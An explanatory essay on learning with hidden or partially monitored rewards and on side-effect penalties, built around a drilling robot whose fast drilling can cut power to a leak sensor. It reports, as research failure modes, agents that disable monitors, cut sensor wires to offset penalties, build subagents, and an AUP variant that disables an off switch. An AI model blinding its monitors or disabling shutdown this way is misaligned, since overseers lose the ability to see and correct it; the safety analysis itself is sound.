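The theory of partial monitoring shows when better learning methods can help. In a partial monitoring game, a learner repeatedly chooses an action while an opponent chooses an outcome. Together, these determine a loss, which the learner never sees, and a signal, which it does. The learner knows from the start what loss and signal each combination produces, but not which outcomes the opponent will choose. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss it would have had by always choosing the single action that was best in hindsight.

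In *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018) give a two-action example of a game they call hopeless.

| | Loss under outcome A | Loss under outcome B | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | 1 | Always the same |
| Action 2 | 1 | 0 | Always the same |

Suppose the game lasts n rounds and the outcome is either A every time or B every time. The learner gets the same signals in both cases, so it behaves the same way. If it chooses action 1 in m rounds on average, its regret is n − m under A and m under B. These add up to n for any learner, so every learner has a regret of at least n/2 in one of the two cases.

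Lattimore and Szepesvári completed a proof that every game with finitely many actions and outcomes belongs to one of four classes, which differ in how fast the best possible learner's regret grows in the worst case. The figures below leave out constants and logarithmic factors, which vary from game to game.

| Class | Growth of regret | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | None | 0 | 0 |
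| Easy | √n | 100 | 1,000 |
| Hard | n^(2/3) | 464 | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | n | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The average regret per round shrinks toward zero as play continues in easy and hard games, but not in hopeless ones. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) calls a game hard if the learner has to accept a lot of regret to get information.

Adding a single informative action can make a hopeless game learnable. Lattimore and Szepesvári describe a spam filter that loses 1 for each wrong label and never learns which labels were wrong. They then let it answer "don't know", which carries a loss of c and reveals whether the message was spam. If c is above 1/2, the game is hard, because guessing at even odds loses only 1/2 on average, so "don't know" is worth choosing only for the information it provides. If c is above 0 and at most 1/2, the game is easy.

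The drilling robot's problem also fits this framework if the robot knows how bad a leak is and only has to learn how common leaks are. Let p be the share of walls in which drilling causes a leak. Fast drilling averages 12 − 100p, slow drilling averages 6 − 10p, and doing nothing is worth 0. Fast drilling is best when p is below about 6.7%, slow drilling is best from there to 60%, and doing nothing is best above that. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) gives a simple test for games with two outcomes, leaving aside some degenerate cases. The learner lists the actions that could be best in order, as above, and the game is easy if no two neighbors in the list are both uninformative. Slow drilling reveals whether there was a pipe to hit, and it sits between the two actions that reveal nothing, so this game is easy.

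Without a sensor, the game becomes hopeless. Slow drilling is then worse than fast drilling on every wall, so the only options left are fast drilling and doing nothing. Fast drilling is better than doing nothing if p is below 12%, but neither action gives any information about p.

So an agent can sometimes learn about an action even when its harm is hidden. The robot can learn about fast drilling from slow drilling, because leaks are equally common at both speeds and it knows how much harm a missed leak does. If it didn't know that, it couldn't find out by drilling slowly, however many holes it drilled. And if nobody reconnected the sensor, one fast hole would also keep the robot from detecting leaks at every later wall. A game with a fixed table of signals can't represent that lasting effect.

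### Rewards that a monitor can hide

Researchers at the University of Alberta introduced the monitored Markov decision process in 2024 to cover these harder cases. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes it as two linked processes, an environment and a monitor.

- The environment has its own states, actions and rewards, as in any reinforcement learning problem. For the robot, these are the wall, the drilling speed and the owner's gain or loss.
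- The monitor also has states and actions. Its state might be whether the leak sensor has power, and a monitor action might be asking an inspector to look.
- The monitor has its own reward, which is often negative because inspections cost money. The agent always sees this reward.
- After each step, the monitor either shows the agent the true environment reward or gives it a blank, written ⊥.

The agent chooses an environment action and a monitor action together. The monitor's next state depends on both actions and on the state of the environment, so drilling can cut power to a sensor. The agent's goal is to maximize the total reward from the environment and the monitor, including environment rewards it never sees. If a supervisor goes home, the agent no longer sees the environment rewards, but its goal stays the same.

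Unlike the agent in a POMDP, this agent sees the state of the environment and of the monitor, and only the reward can be hidden. The model can therefore represent a leak only as a random loss in the reward for drilling. It wouldn't fit a hidden leak that softened the next wall and made that wall dangerous to drill.

Parisi and colleagues show why a standard way of exploring fails when an agent can't always see its rewards. Many algorithms are optimistic: they give a poorly known action a high value so that the agent will try it. Either the action turns out to be good or the observed reward corrects the estimate. Suppose an agent is near the left end of a corridor, with a small coin at that end and a large coin at the far end. It can see what a coin is worth only if it first pushes a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent values both coins equally highly, so it goes to the nearer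 one without pushing the button. Because it never sees what that coin is worth, its estimate stays high and it collects the small coin forever.

In one proposed method, the agent regularly seeks out the combination of state and action it has tried least, even if that looks like a bad choice. The proof that this leads to the best policy holds only if the monitor can eventually show every reward and the agent can get from any situation to any other.

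#### Problems with no discoverable best policy

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, call a problem solvable if some policy is best under every set of rewards that the agent can't rule out. Suppose the monitor shows the reward for slow drilling but always gives a blank after fast drilling, whose average reward could be anything from −88 to 12. The robot should drill fast if the average is 12 and slowly if it is −88, but it can't learn the average from experience, so the problem is unsolvable. If fast drilling could never be worth more than 4, slow drilling would be best whatever the hidden reward was, so the robot wouldn't need to see it. They call an unsolvable problem hopeless if every policy is best under some possible set of rewards, as happens when the agent never sees any reward.

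An agent must still act when its problem is unsolvable. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) aim for what they call the minimax-optimal policy. The agent assumes that every reward the monitor can never show has the lowest possible value, and follows the best policy under that assumption. In the drilling problem, this pessimistic assumption assigns −88 to fast drilling, so the robot drills slowly, which is the right choice.

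A pessimistic robot makes the same choice even when the hidden reward is good. If leaks were half as common, fast drilling would be better by 1.5 per wall, but the robot would still drill slowly. If there were no sensor at either speed, it would assume the worst about both and stop drilling, though fast drilling is worth 2 on average with the original numbers.

### Looking first, then assuming the worst

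A pessimistic agent, which assumes the worst about every unseen reward, may give up on an action before finding out that the monitor would have shown its reward on the tenth try. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, therefore alternates between episodes in which the agent tries to observe rewards and episodes in which it tries to collect them.

1. The agent records how states follow one another, what monitoring costs, and the average environment reward it has seen for each action in each state. It counts only the tries on which the monitor showed the reward.
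2. If it has seen a reward N times, it plans with the average plus a bonus of β ÷ √N, where β is a constant. With β = 1, the bonus is 0.5 after four sightings and 0.1 after a hundred. Similar bonuses cover its uncertainty about the monitor's costs and about what state comes next.
3. If it has never seen a reward, it plans with the lowest reward possible in the task.
4. In "observe" episodes, it ignores the task and tries to see rewards that it hasn't seen before.
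5. In "optimize" episodes, it follows the plan from steps 2 and 3.

In an observe episode, the agent needs an estimate of how likely another try is to reveal a reward. After n tries and n blanks, it uses the highest probability that is still reasonably compatible with that record:

1 − e^(−b/n)

Another constant, b, sets how cautious the agent is about giving up. If b is 3, the estimate is 26% after 10 blanks and 3% after 100. The agent therefore has less incentive to investigate an action after a long run of blanks, and this incentive disappears once the monitor has shown the reward.

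In the experiments, the permitted number of observe episodes grew with the logarithm of the total number of episodes. With a base of 1.005, the agent observes in almost all of the first 1,460 or so episodes. By episode 10,000 it has observed in about 1,850, and by episode 100,000 in about 2,300.

Kazemipour and colleagues removed parts of the algorithm to see whether it needed them. Without pessimism, the agent kept returning to places where the monitor never showed the reward, because it stayed optimistic about them. With pessimism but no observe episodes, the agent did well when the monitor always worked, but when the monitor showed rewards only occasionally, it gave up too early on rewards it could have seen.

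#### How long learning takes

Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of minimax-optimal at all but a limited number of time steps. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, that number is

|S| |A| H ÷ (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ)

|S| and |A| are the numbers of joint states and joint actions, H is the longest an episode can last, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. The last symbol, ρ, is the smallest nonzero chance that the monitor shows a reward.

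The bound grows with 1/ρ because the agent has to act many times for each reward it sees. To see a reward 100 times, it needs 100 tries if the monitor always works, but about 2,000 if the monitor works 5% of the time. A better algorithm can't avoid this. Even for an agent that only has to pick the best of several actions, with no changing states, Kazemipour and colleagues prove that the number of tries needed in the worst case is proportional to 1/ρ. (If 1/ρ is small compared with the number of states, learning how the states follow one another takes longer than learning the rewards.)

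The bound is not very useful for predicting actual training times. With a discount factor of 0.99, the term 1/(1 − γ)⁵ alone multiplies it by ten billion.

Rewards that the monitor never shows don't count toward ρ, so they add nothing to the bound, even though a reward that appears once in a million tries can make it enormous. When a reward never appears, the agent only has to do well in the world where that reward is as bad as possible, without learning its actual value.

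### The Bottleneck experiment

Kazemipour and colleagues tested the algorithm in a small grid world called Bottleneck. An episode ends when the agent stops at a treasure chest, for a reward of 1, or at some gold bars, for a reward of 0.1. The agent loses 10 when it enters a cell with a snake. It also loses 10 when it enters certain other cells, but the monitor never shows it that loss. A button turns the monitor on and off, and the agent loses 0.2 for each step with the monitor on. When it is on, one version of the monitor shows all the other rewards, while a second version shows them only 5% of the time.

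The agent learned to reach the treasure and avoid both the snake and the hidden losses. Learning took much longer with the 5% monitor, as the theory predicts. When the researchers told the agent in advance how that monitor worked, it needed about 30% fewer steps. The results are averages over 30 runs.

The comparison algorithm, proposed by Parisi and colleagues, seeks out whatever it has tried least. It kept entering the cells with hidden losses. Its initial guesses for every reward were random and close to zero, and nothing corrected them for the hidden cells. Kazemipour and colleagues point out that it would eventually find the minimax-optimal policy if its initial guesses were pessimistic. In further tests they gave it pessimistic guesses, but it still learned more slowly, particularly when the monitor had many states and actions.

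They also ran both algorithms on 48 existing benchmarks. The new one did better in 43 and about equally well in 5. None of the 48 contains a reward that the monitor never shows, so these results are evidence only that the algorithm explores efficiently. The evidence that it handles hidden harm comes from Bottleneck, where every hidden reward really is the worst possible. Pessimism is correct in that case, so the experiment can't show how much reward the agent would lose by being pessimistic if some of the hidden cells were safe shortcuts.

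Under the best policy in Bottleneck, the agent switches the monitor off whenever an episode begins with it on. It has nothing left to learn, so it has no reason to give up reward to keep watching. This is correct in a world that never changes, but if someone later moved the snake onto the agent's usual path, the agent would walk into it without observing the penalty.

#### Harm done while learning

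Kazemipour and colleagues report returns from test episodes in which the agent isn't exploring. These returns leave out the losses the agent incurred while learning which cells to avoid, and those losses matter for an agent in a real building.

A run of blanks never proves that a reward is unobservable. If the monitor showed a reward on 5% of tries, 90 tries would all be blank about 1% of the time. If it showed the reward on 0.1% of tries, reaching the same confidence would take about 4,600 tries. Suppose the drilling robot makes 90 fast holes before ruling out fast drilling. On average, nine leak unnoticed, and the owner ends up 270 worse off than if the robot had drilled slowly. Even one such try is too risky for an agent that might delete a company's only backup. The algorithm also keeps running observe episodes indefinitely, though their number grows slowly.

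Telling the agent how the monitor works avoids much of this harm. An agent that already knows the sensor fails during fast drilling can assume the worst from the start, without drilling 90 fast holes to learn that the reading will be blank. A simulator could teach it the same thing by reproducing only the sensor's failure, so its designers wouldn't need to know what harm the failure might hide.

The guarantee also doesn't rule out permanent damage, because it compares the agent with the best it could do from its current state. Suppose one fast hole permanently destroys the sensor, and nobody resets the building between episodes. The robot can meet the guarantee from then on by doing as well as possible without the sensor, even though it would have done better by keeping the sensor working.

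### Guessing hidden rewards from visible ones

The algorithm keeps a separate record for every combination of state and action, so it can't learn anything about one wall from another. Mohammedalamen and Bowling replaced these records with a neural network that predicts rewards. They trained the network only on rewards the monitor had shown, and the agent then learned from the network's predictions.

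The test used a simulated robot that waters eight plants in a 10 × 10 room. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one and loses 0.2 for watering the floor. A table covering every situation would need more than 10¹⁸ states. In one version, the monitor shows rewards only in the left half of the room. A strictly pessimistic agent would assume the worst about the right half and stay out of it. The agent with the neural network watered the plants in both halves about equally well, even though the problem is formally unsolvable, because it had learned what a dry plant looks like and dry plants look the same in both halves.

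The researchers then put cacti in the right half, where the monitor shows nothing. Watering a cactus reduces the reward by 1. The network received different inputs for cacti and ordinary plants, but it had never received a reward signal for a cactus, and the robot watered cacti and ordinary plants at similar rates.

The drilling robot could make the same mistake. After many slow holes, it might correctly predict that one fast hole in ten will leak, but wrongly predict that each leak will do 10 units of damage, as leaks did when the alarm worked. It would then value fast drilling at 11 when the true value is 2.

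To make the agent more cautious, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward networks from different random starting points. The networks' predictions tend to be similar for familiar plants and to differ for unfamiliar ones. One cautious policy is trained by repeatedly drawing ten networks and improving its result under the one that predicts the lowest reward. In this experiment the agent could see the rewards for cacti, and the unmonitored half also contained kinds of plant it had never encountered. The ordinary agent watered one of these new kinds about 4 times per episode, though with wide variation between runs, and the cautious agent watered it about 0.8 times. The cautious agent watered the familiar plants in the unmonitored half 16% more often than the ordinary one.

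This is a better compromise than assuming the worst about everything unseen, but it depends on the networks disagreeing when their predictions are unreliable. Five hundred networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. They are likely to do so when predicting leak costs, since every reported leak in the robot's experience cost 10.

### When the monitor misleads

These methods assume that the monitor shows either the true reward or a blank. That assumption fails for the robot at the start of this section, because the owner's software reported 12 when the true reward was −88. Pessimism can't help that robot, because it applies only to rewards the agent has never seen. It stops applying after a single false reading, and the robot has a record of fast drilling earning 12 on every wall.

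A monitor can also mislead when every reward it shows is true. Suppose fast drilling cuts the sensor's power only when the bit hits a pipe. The monitor then shows 12 for every dry wall and a blank for every leak. The rewards it shows average 12, which is too high because it leaves out the leaks. Kazemipour and colleagues exclude this case in their formal definition, which requires the rewards shown for an action to average to its true mean. That requirement fails whenever the harm itself causes the blank, as it would for a car whose cameras stop working only in serious crashes.

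In this example, the robot could get the right answer by counting each blank as −88, since 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 88 = 2. But the same rule would be useless with a monitor that fails at random 95% of the time, because almost every action would look disastrous. The right rule depends on why the blanks occur, which the agent can't work out from the rewards alone.

The agent must also be able to tell a blank from a zero. In Bottleneck, ordinary cells are worth zero, so an agent that read blanks as zeros would treat the hidden −10 cells as ordinary ones. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested this in a version of the watering task where the robot could observe its reward for a penalty of 0.2. The robot that counted blanks as zeros never stopped observing its reward. When the researchers discarded the blanks, the robot observed its reward only when it was watering. The agent with the reward network soon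 learned to water without observing its reward.

Real sensors, including the robot's leak sensor, often send nothing equivalent to a blank. If the leak sensor sent a "dry" message every minute, a missing message would serve as the blank, and the robot could become pessimistic as soon as the messages stopped.

Finally, the agent has to know the lowest possible reward, though a rough figure may be enough. The drilling robot will choose slow drilling if it assigns fast drilling a reward below 5, so a designer who set the lowest reward at −20 instead of −88 would get the same behavior. The figure matters more when the safe alternative is also bad. If slow drilling averaged −30 because it risked bringing down a ceiling, and the robot had to make the hole, the same guess of −20 would make it choose fast drilling.

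## Side-effect penalties and harm the agent cannot see

A learning agent can't discover a harm that never shows up in its rewards. Side-effect penalties try to get around this by charging the agent for changing the world, whether or not its reward mentions the change. The robot's owner wouldn't have to list leaks, scorched wallpaper and everything else that can go wrong with a drill. Lindner and colleagues write most of these penalties in one form:

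score = task reward − λ × d(s, s′)

Here s is the state the agent has brought about, s′ is the baseline state it is compared with, and d measures how far apart they are. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* illustrates that the weight should be large enough to outweigh the second an agent saves by walking through a vase, but small enough that an agent making an omelette still breaks the eggs.

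The agent has to know the state s to apply the formula as written. The two main penalties, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, come from work on agents that see the state, but a robot with a broken leak sensor can't see all of it.

### Relative reachability

Relative reachability measures how much of the world an action puts out of reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

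R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

where the maximum runs over the agent's policies, N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never get to has 0. With γ = 1, R is the best chance of ever getting there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

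A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, so the penalty is the maximum of 1 whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. With relative reachability, the penalty rises with the number of vases broken. Two vases have four combinations of intact and broken. Breaking one vase puts two combinations out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both puts three out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75.

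The drilling robot's world also has four states if we describe it by whether the pipe is sound and whether the sensor has power. (The hole is the same at either speed.) If a plumber can repair a leak but nobody can reconnect the sensor, and γ is 1, a robot that does nothing can still reach all four states, since it could later drill until it hit a pipe. The penalty is 0.5 after a fast hole, because the two states with a working sensor are out of reach, and 0 after a slow one. Even if the stated reward ignores leaks, slow drilling scores higher whenever the penalty's weight is above 12.

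But this penalty is for the dead sensor, not the leak. It is 0.5 whether or not the pipe leaks, because the plumber could still repair a leaking pipe and the robot could still puncture a sound one. If the designer left the sensor's power out of the state, the only states would be "sound" and "leaking". The robot could reach both, so fast drilling would carry no penalty.

The formula treats a hidden leak as reversible because its policies choose actions based on the actual state. Such a policy can include the rule "if the pipe leaks, call the plumber". A robot with a dead sensor can't follow that rule because it can't tell when the pipe is leaking. If the plumber opens a wall only after an alarm, the robot's real chance of ending up with a sound pipe is 0.9, but the formula gives 1.

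### The choice of baseline

The result also depends on the baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* tests three baselines in small grid worlds. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries sushi toward a hungry person. An agent that compares the world with its starting state takes the sushi off the belt, because many states become unreachable once the person eats it.

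The inaction baseline, the world as if the agent had never acted, removes that incentive but creates another. In a second test, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. An agent penalized using discounted relative reachability collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

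Lindner and colleagues call this offsetting and compare it to covering one's tracks. An agent can also offset by destroying observation. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) review an earlier penalty that compares a very long list of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, with their baseline values. Suppose the leak alarm is on the robot's list and the robot drills a slow hole into a pipe. The alarm would be silent if the robot had never drilled, so the robot pays a penalty at every step while it sounds. Repairing the pipe would end the penalty, but so would cutting the sensor's wire, which is probably quicker.

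Naiff and Goel assume in a footnote that the agent doesn't tamper with its own world model to cheat itself. Cutting the wire leaves the model intact, so that assumption doesn't rule it out. Adding the pipe's condition to the list would help, provided the robot remembered that the alarm had sounded.

A software agent could have a similar reason to cut off its own access. Suppose it used a login code to start a long job on a server, and the code has since expired. If the agent had never acted, it would now have no access to the server, so a penalty on gaining abilities penalizes it at every step for what it can do there. Closing the connection ends the penalty, but the agent can then no longer observe the job. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a more general weakness, which is that these penalties depend on what the agent could do in the future, so an agent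 can sometimes lower them by restricting its own future actions. It can also build a second machine that it doesn't fully control and leave the work to that machine.

The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized once for each change and gains nothing by undoing it. With this baseline, relative reachability passed both conveyor-belt tests and a third test, in which the agent must avoid pushing a box into a corner.

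Comparing one step at a time can miss delayed harm. Just after the agent makes a hole quickly, the wall looks much as it would if the agent had worked slowly, and the water damage appears days later. The remedy is to simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing more, from both the actual state and the baseline, and compare the two futures. But then the agent has no incentive to prevent a delayed harm it has already been penalized for. Flo, in a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, describes this as a tradeoff between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding offsetting.

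### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces reachable states with achievable goals. In the version by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals that the agent doesn't have to pursue. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could achieve on that goal if it took action a in state s and then did its best. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the penalty is

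Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximizes

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) ÷ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The last sum puts the penalty on a common scale, so multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten changes nothing.

The idea is that an action that makes one goal harder to achieve tends to make others harder too. Breaking a machine interferes with every goal that needs the machine, probably including the one the designer forgot to state. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) formalizes this with an agent that learns its true objective only after a delay and should meanwhile stay able to complete many plausible objectives. For example, the drilling robot's owner might not say that leaks matter until the hole is finished. If the robot assigns probability p to leaks mattering, fast drilling is worth 12 − 10p on average and slow drilling 6 − p, so it should drill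 slowly when p is above two-thirds.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds, each with its own side effect, such as wedging a crate in a corner or disabling an off switch. They scored each side effect at −2 but left this out of the agent's reward. With randomly drawn auxiliary goals and a perfect model for planning, AUP got the best outcome in all five worlds, and relative reachability with an inaction baseline did so in three. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended the method to much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where a single random auxiliary goal was enough to avoid many side effects.

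The agents in the five grid worlds never received the −2, but they could see the crate and the switch. Because AUP gets its information from the state, it can avoid a harm that doesn't affect the reward. When a leak is hidden, the agent can't get information about it from either the reward or the state.

#### Three goals for the drilling robot

Suppose the robot has one auxiliary goal, worth 1 if the robot achieves it and 0 otherwise. The sensor misses nothing, the pipe is undamaged before drilling, and a plumber comes only if the alarm sounds. The table shows the robot's best chance of success after each action.

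| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Drill slowly | Drill fast | Penalty, slow | Penalty, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pipe ends up sound | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| The sensor shows no leak | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Report correctly whether it leaks | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

If the robot drills slowly, a plumber responds to any alarm and repairs the leak, so in the end the pipe isn't leaking and the sensor is quiet. If it drills fast, nobody repairs any leak, and the robot's best report is "no leak", which is right nine times in ten.

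If the stated reward leaves out leaks, fast drilling scores 12 − 0.1λ with the first or third goal, and slow drilling scores 6, so slow drilling scores higher when λ is above 60. With the second goal, fast drilling scores 6 more than slow drilling for any λ. A goal of never setting off the alarm would be worse than no penalty, because slow drilling would lose 0.1λ and fast drilling would lose nothing.

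With all three goals together, the fast penalty is 0.2 ÷ 3, and the weight has to exceed 90. Nine more goals that drilling doesn't affect would raise that threshold to 360. If drilling at either speed damages a goal, there may be no weight at which the robot chooses slow drilling. Suppose the goals are a sound pipe and a wall without a hole. Fast drilling then scores 12 − 0.55λ and slow drilling 6 − 0.5λ. As the weight rises, the robot drills fast until λ reaches about 22 and then stops drilling, though the owner would prefer that it drill slowly.

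Whether AUP protects observation therefore depends on the choice of auxiliary goals. The reporting goal protects it most directly, since it measures the ability that fast drilling destroys. But the robot only has to keep the ability to find out and never has to use it. If an inspector would open the wall on request, the robot could still report correctly after drilling a fast hole, so the penalty would be 0 even if the robot never made the request. The goal also needs a deadline, for the same reason that the definition of an observation-destroying action does.

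Random goals might offer some protection if they are defined on observations. Suppose each goal assigns one random value between 0 and 1 to a final reading of "alarm" and another to "silence". While the sensor works, the robot can bring about either reading, so it can get the higher value, which averages 2/3. After drilling a fast hole, it can get only the value of "silence", which averages 1/2. Over many such goals, the scaled penalty is (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 0.25, so a weight above 24 is enough to make slow drilling score higher. The protection would fail if the robot could feed the sensor false readings, because both readings would then stay available after a fast hole.

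Turner and colleagues speculate in *Conservative Agency* that a few goals related to the task would make an agent conservative in partially observable environments too, but they didn't test this. They imagine training an agent to handle vases before giving it a more ambitious job. By analogy, the drilling robot could first learn to inspect pipes.

#### Learning the penalty from the same sensor

So far the robot has known every probability in the table. In the *Conservative Agency* tests, agents instead learned their Q-values over 6,000 practice episodes, receiving the auxiliary rewards as they went. To learn values for the goal of a sound pipe this way, the robot needs feedback on whether it succeeded. If the owner's software takes that feedback from the sensor's log, the goal depends on the log rather than the pipe, and every fast hole counts as a success. The robot then learns a value of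 1 for fast drilling, and the penalty disappears. The reporting goal fails in the same way if the software checks the robot's reports against the log.

Relative reachability has a similar problem, because the agent in those experiments built its map of reachable states from the transitions it had observed. A robot that never sees a leak caused by drilling quickly would record that drilling quickly doesn't damage pipes. An inspector could correct the mistake by opening a random sample of walls.

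An error about the sensor has the same effect as an error about the pipe. If the robot estimates that fast drilling cuts the power with probability q, it calculates a penalty of 0.1q, and slow drilling scores higher only if λ exceeds 60 ÷ q. If it considers a power cut 10% likely, λ must exceed 600.

### When the baseline already contains a dead sensor

Suppose the robot has drilled one fast hole, perhaps by mistake, and is about to drill another. Its auxiliary goal is to report correctly whether there is any leak, and λ is 100. The stepwise baseline now starts from a building with a dead sensor.

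| Second action | Chance of a correct report | Scaled penalty | Score with λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Drill slowly | 0.81 | 0.09 ÷ 0.9 = 0.1 | 6 − 10 = −4 |
| Drill fast | 0.81 | 0.09 ÷ 0.9 = 0.1 | 12 − 10 = 2 |

With a working sensor, the same robot would have drilled slowly, scoring 6 instead of 2. Once the sensor is dead, the penalty is the same at both speeds, so the robot drills fast. Drilling fast is reasonable if nobody can fix the sensor, since slow drilling no longer protects anyone.

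But suppose an electrician offers to restore the power, today only. Accepting would raise the chance of a correct report from 0.9 to 1, because a pipe that is already leaking would set off the alarm. AUP penalizes this change too, because it counts increases in ability as well as decreases. The robot would lose about 11 by accepting and then gain 6 by drilling slowly, for a total of about −5, which is worse than declining and drilling fast.

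Turner and colleagues penalize increases as well as decreases because an agent that expects its operators to shut it down can raise its ability to achieve almost any goal by avoiding shutdown, and a penalty on decreases alone wouldn't discourage that. In their off-switch test, the decrease-only version of AUP disabled the switch. For the drilling robot, though, a decrease-only penalty would work better. It wouldn't penalize restoring the sensor, so the robot would accept the offer and score 6.

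The original inaction baseline would also help here. If the robot had never drilled, it could report correctly with certainty, so the penalty for its lost ability would continue until someone restored the sensor. Lindner and colleagues argue that some offsetting is desirable. Their example is an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and should close it so the wind doesn't knock over a vase. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline that lets an agent undo harm it did along the way without undoing its task. If an agent can lose its sensors, the baseline should also let it repair them.

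### The objection that states must be observable

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) argues that impact measures don't suit advanced agents in open-ended environments because the measures require observable states. Osogami adds in a footnote that little research has examined them under partial observability. Osogami instead proposes regulating the sequences of actions an agent takes without human involvement, since an agent can always observe its own actions. Regulators would allow longer sequences only after shorter or similar ones had proved safe.

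The objection understates what an agent can calculate. The drilling robot doesn't need to observe the leak to compute a penalty of 0.1, because it bases the penalty on a prediction it makes before drilling. Naiff and Goel similarly allow the agent to estimate both the transitions and the features, which gives it its own belief about its impact. But the prediction has to be right, and a robot that learned it from a sensor that goes dead will get it wrong, so the objection has more force against that kind of learning.

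Counting actions wouldn't solve the drilling problem either. Osogami assumes that any one action is harmless in normal conditions, because people can identify the harmful ones during development and exclude them. But fast drilling does its damage in one action, and to exclude it, someone would have to know beforehand that it cuts the sensor's power. Anyone who knew that could also have corrected the robot's model.

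### Side effects on what people know

Both penalties measure what the agent itself could do. Klassen and colleagues instead consider how the agent affects someone who acts after it has finished and may not see what it changed. They want the agent to avoid epistemic side effects, such as leaving that person with a false belief.

They add a term to the robot's reward at the last step:

r′ = w₁ × r + γ × w₂ × E[V(h, s)]

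The robot's ordinary reward is r, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. V(h, s) is the total reward the person can expect when the world is in state s and the person has made observations h. V depends on both because the state determines what will happen to the person and the observations determine what the person will do. The expectation averages over what the robot thinks the person might want.

Klassen and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen. The robot takes utensils and dishes from two cupboards, cooks a meal and leaves. Then a person comes in who can't see inside closed cupboards and hasn't seen what the robot did. Each action lowers the score of whoever takes it by 1, and getting hurt or sick lowers the person's score by more. The person's score is weighted by 4.01, so saving the person one action counts about as much as saving the robot four.

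The researchers compared three robots. One had the ordinary reward, one had the extra term but assumed the person could see everything, and one had the extra term and used the person's actual observations. The table shows the person's additional loss.

| Experiment | Ordinary reward | Assumes the person sees everything | Uses what the person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the person wants the dishes | −7 | 0 | 0 |
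| B: the person wants the utensils | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| C: as A, but the person checks only one cupboard | Can't finish the task | 0 | 0 |
| D: the floor is wet, with a warning sign in the robot's way | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| E: an open cupboard would reveal expired food | −8 | −8 | 0 |

In A to C, the robot in the last column put everything back where the person expected it, at a cost of 4 to itself. The other robots put everything in one cupboard, chosen either for their own convenience or to suit a person who could see where things were. In D, the robot in the last column walked around the sign instead of knocking it over. In E, it closed the cupboard, so the person never learned the food was there and didn't eat it.

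Experiment D is close to the drilling problem, because the robot removes a signal that someone needs and leaves the danger in place. Suppose the owner controls the water valve and acts after the robot has finished. The owner loses 10 on average from a leak after fast drilling and 1 after slow drilling. With a weight of w on the owner's losses, fast drilling scores 12 − 10w and slow drilling scores 6 − w, so slow drilling scores higher if w is above two-thirds. A robot that assumed the owner could see through the wall would expect a loss of 1 at either speed, so it would drill fast whatever the weight.

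The experiments are a demonstration in a very favorable setting. The robot sees the whole state, including the wet floor and the expired food, and the researchers wrote the person's possible strategies by hand. In C, the person followed a strategy that the robot hadn't considered, and putting things back still worked. Klassen and colleagues leave open how a robot would learn what real people value and how they act on what they see.

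A drilling robot would also have to replace the known state s with its belief about the state, and average the owner's losses over the chance of a leak. That gives the right answer only if the belief takes the dead sensor into account. Klassen and colleagues don't try it, but the method could also cover the robot's own loss of sight by treating the robot on its next shift as the person who comes in later.

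Klassen and colleagues name two limits of the method. The extra term counts a false belief only if it lowers the person's expected reward, so an owner's false belief that the pipe was sound would add nothing to the penalty if the owner could do nothing about it. The method also has trouble with goals that involve knowing something, such as finding out where an object is, because it doesn't represent beliefs explicitly.

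### A penalty weight that adjusts to losses

All of these methods need a weight, and for the drilling robot the right one has ranged from 12 to several hundred. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let experience set it. Their method replaces AUP's auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be anything that gives an action a score, such as a small language model reviewing code. If qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a safe baseline action, the penalty is

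Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

The agent picks the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is its own estimate of how good the action is. After each step it observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and the weight changes:

new λ = λ + η × (ℓ − α)

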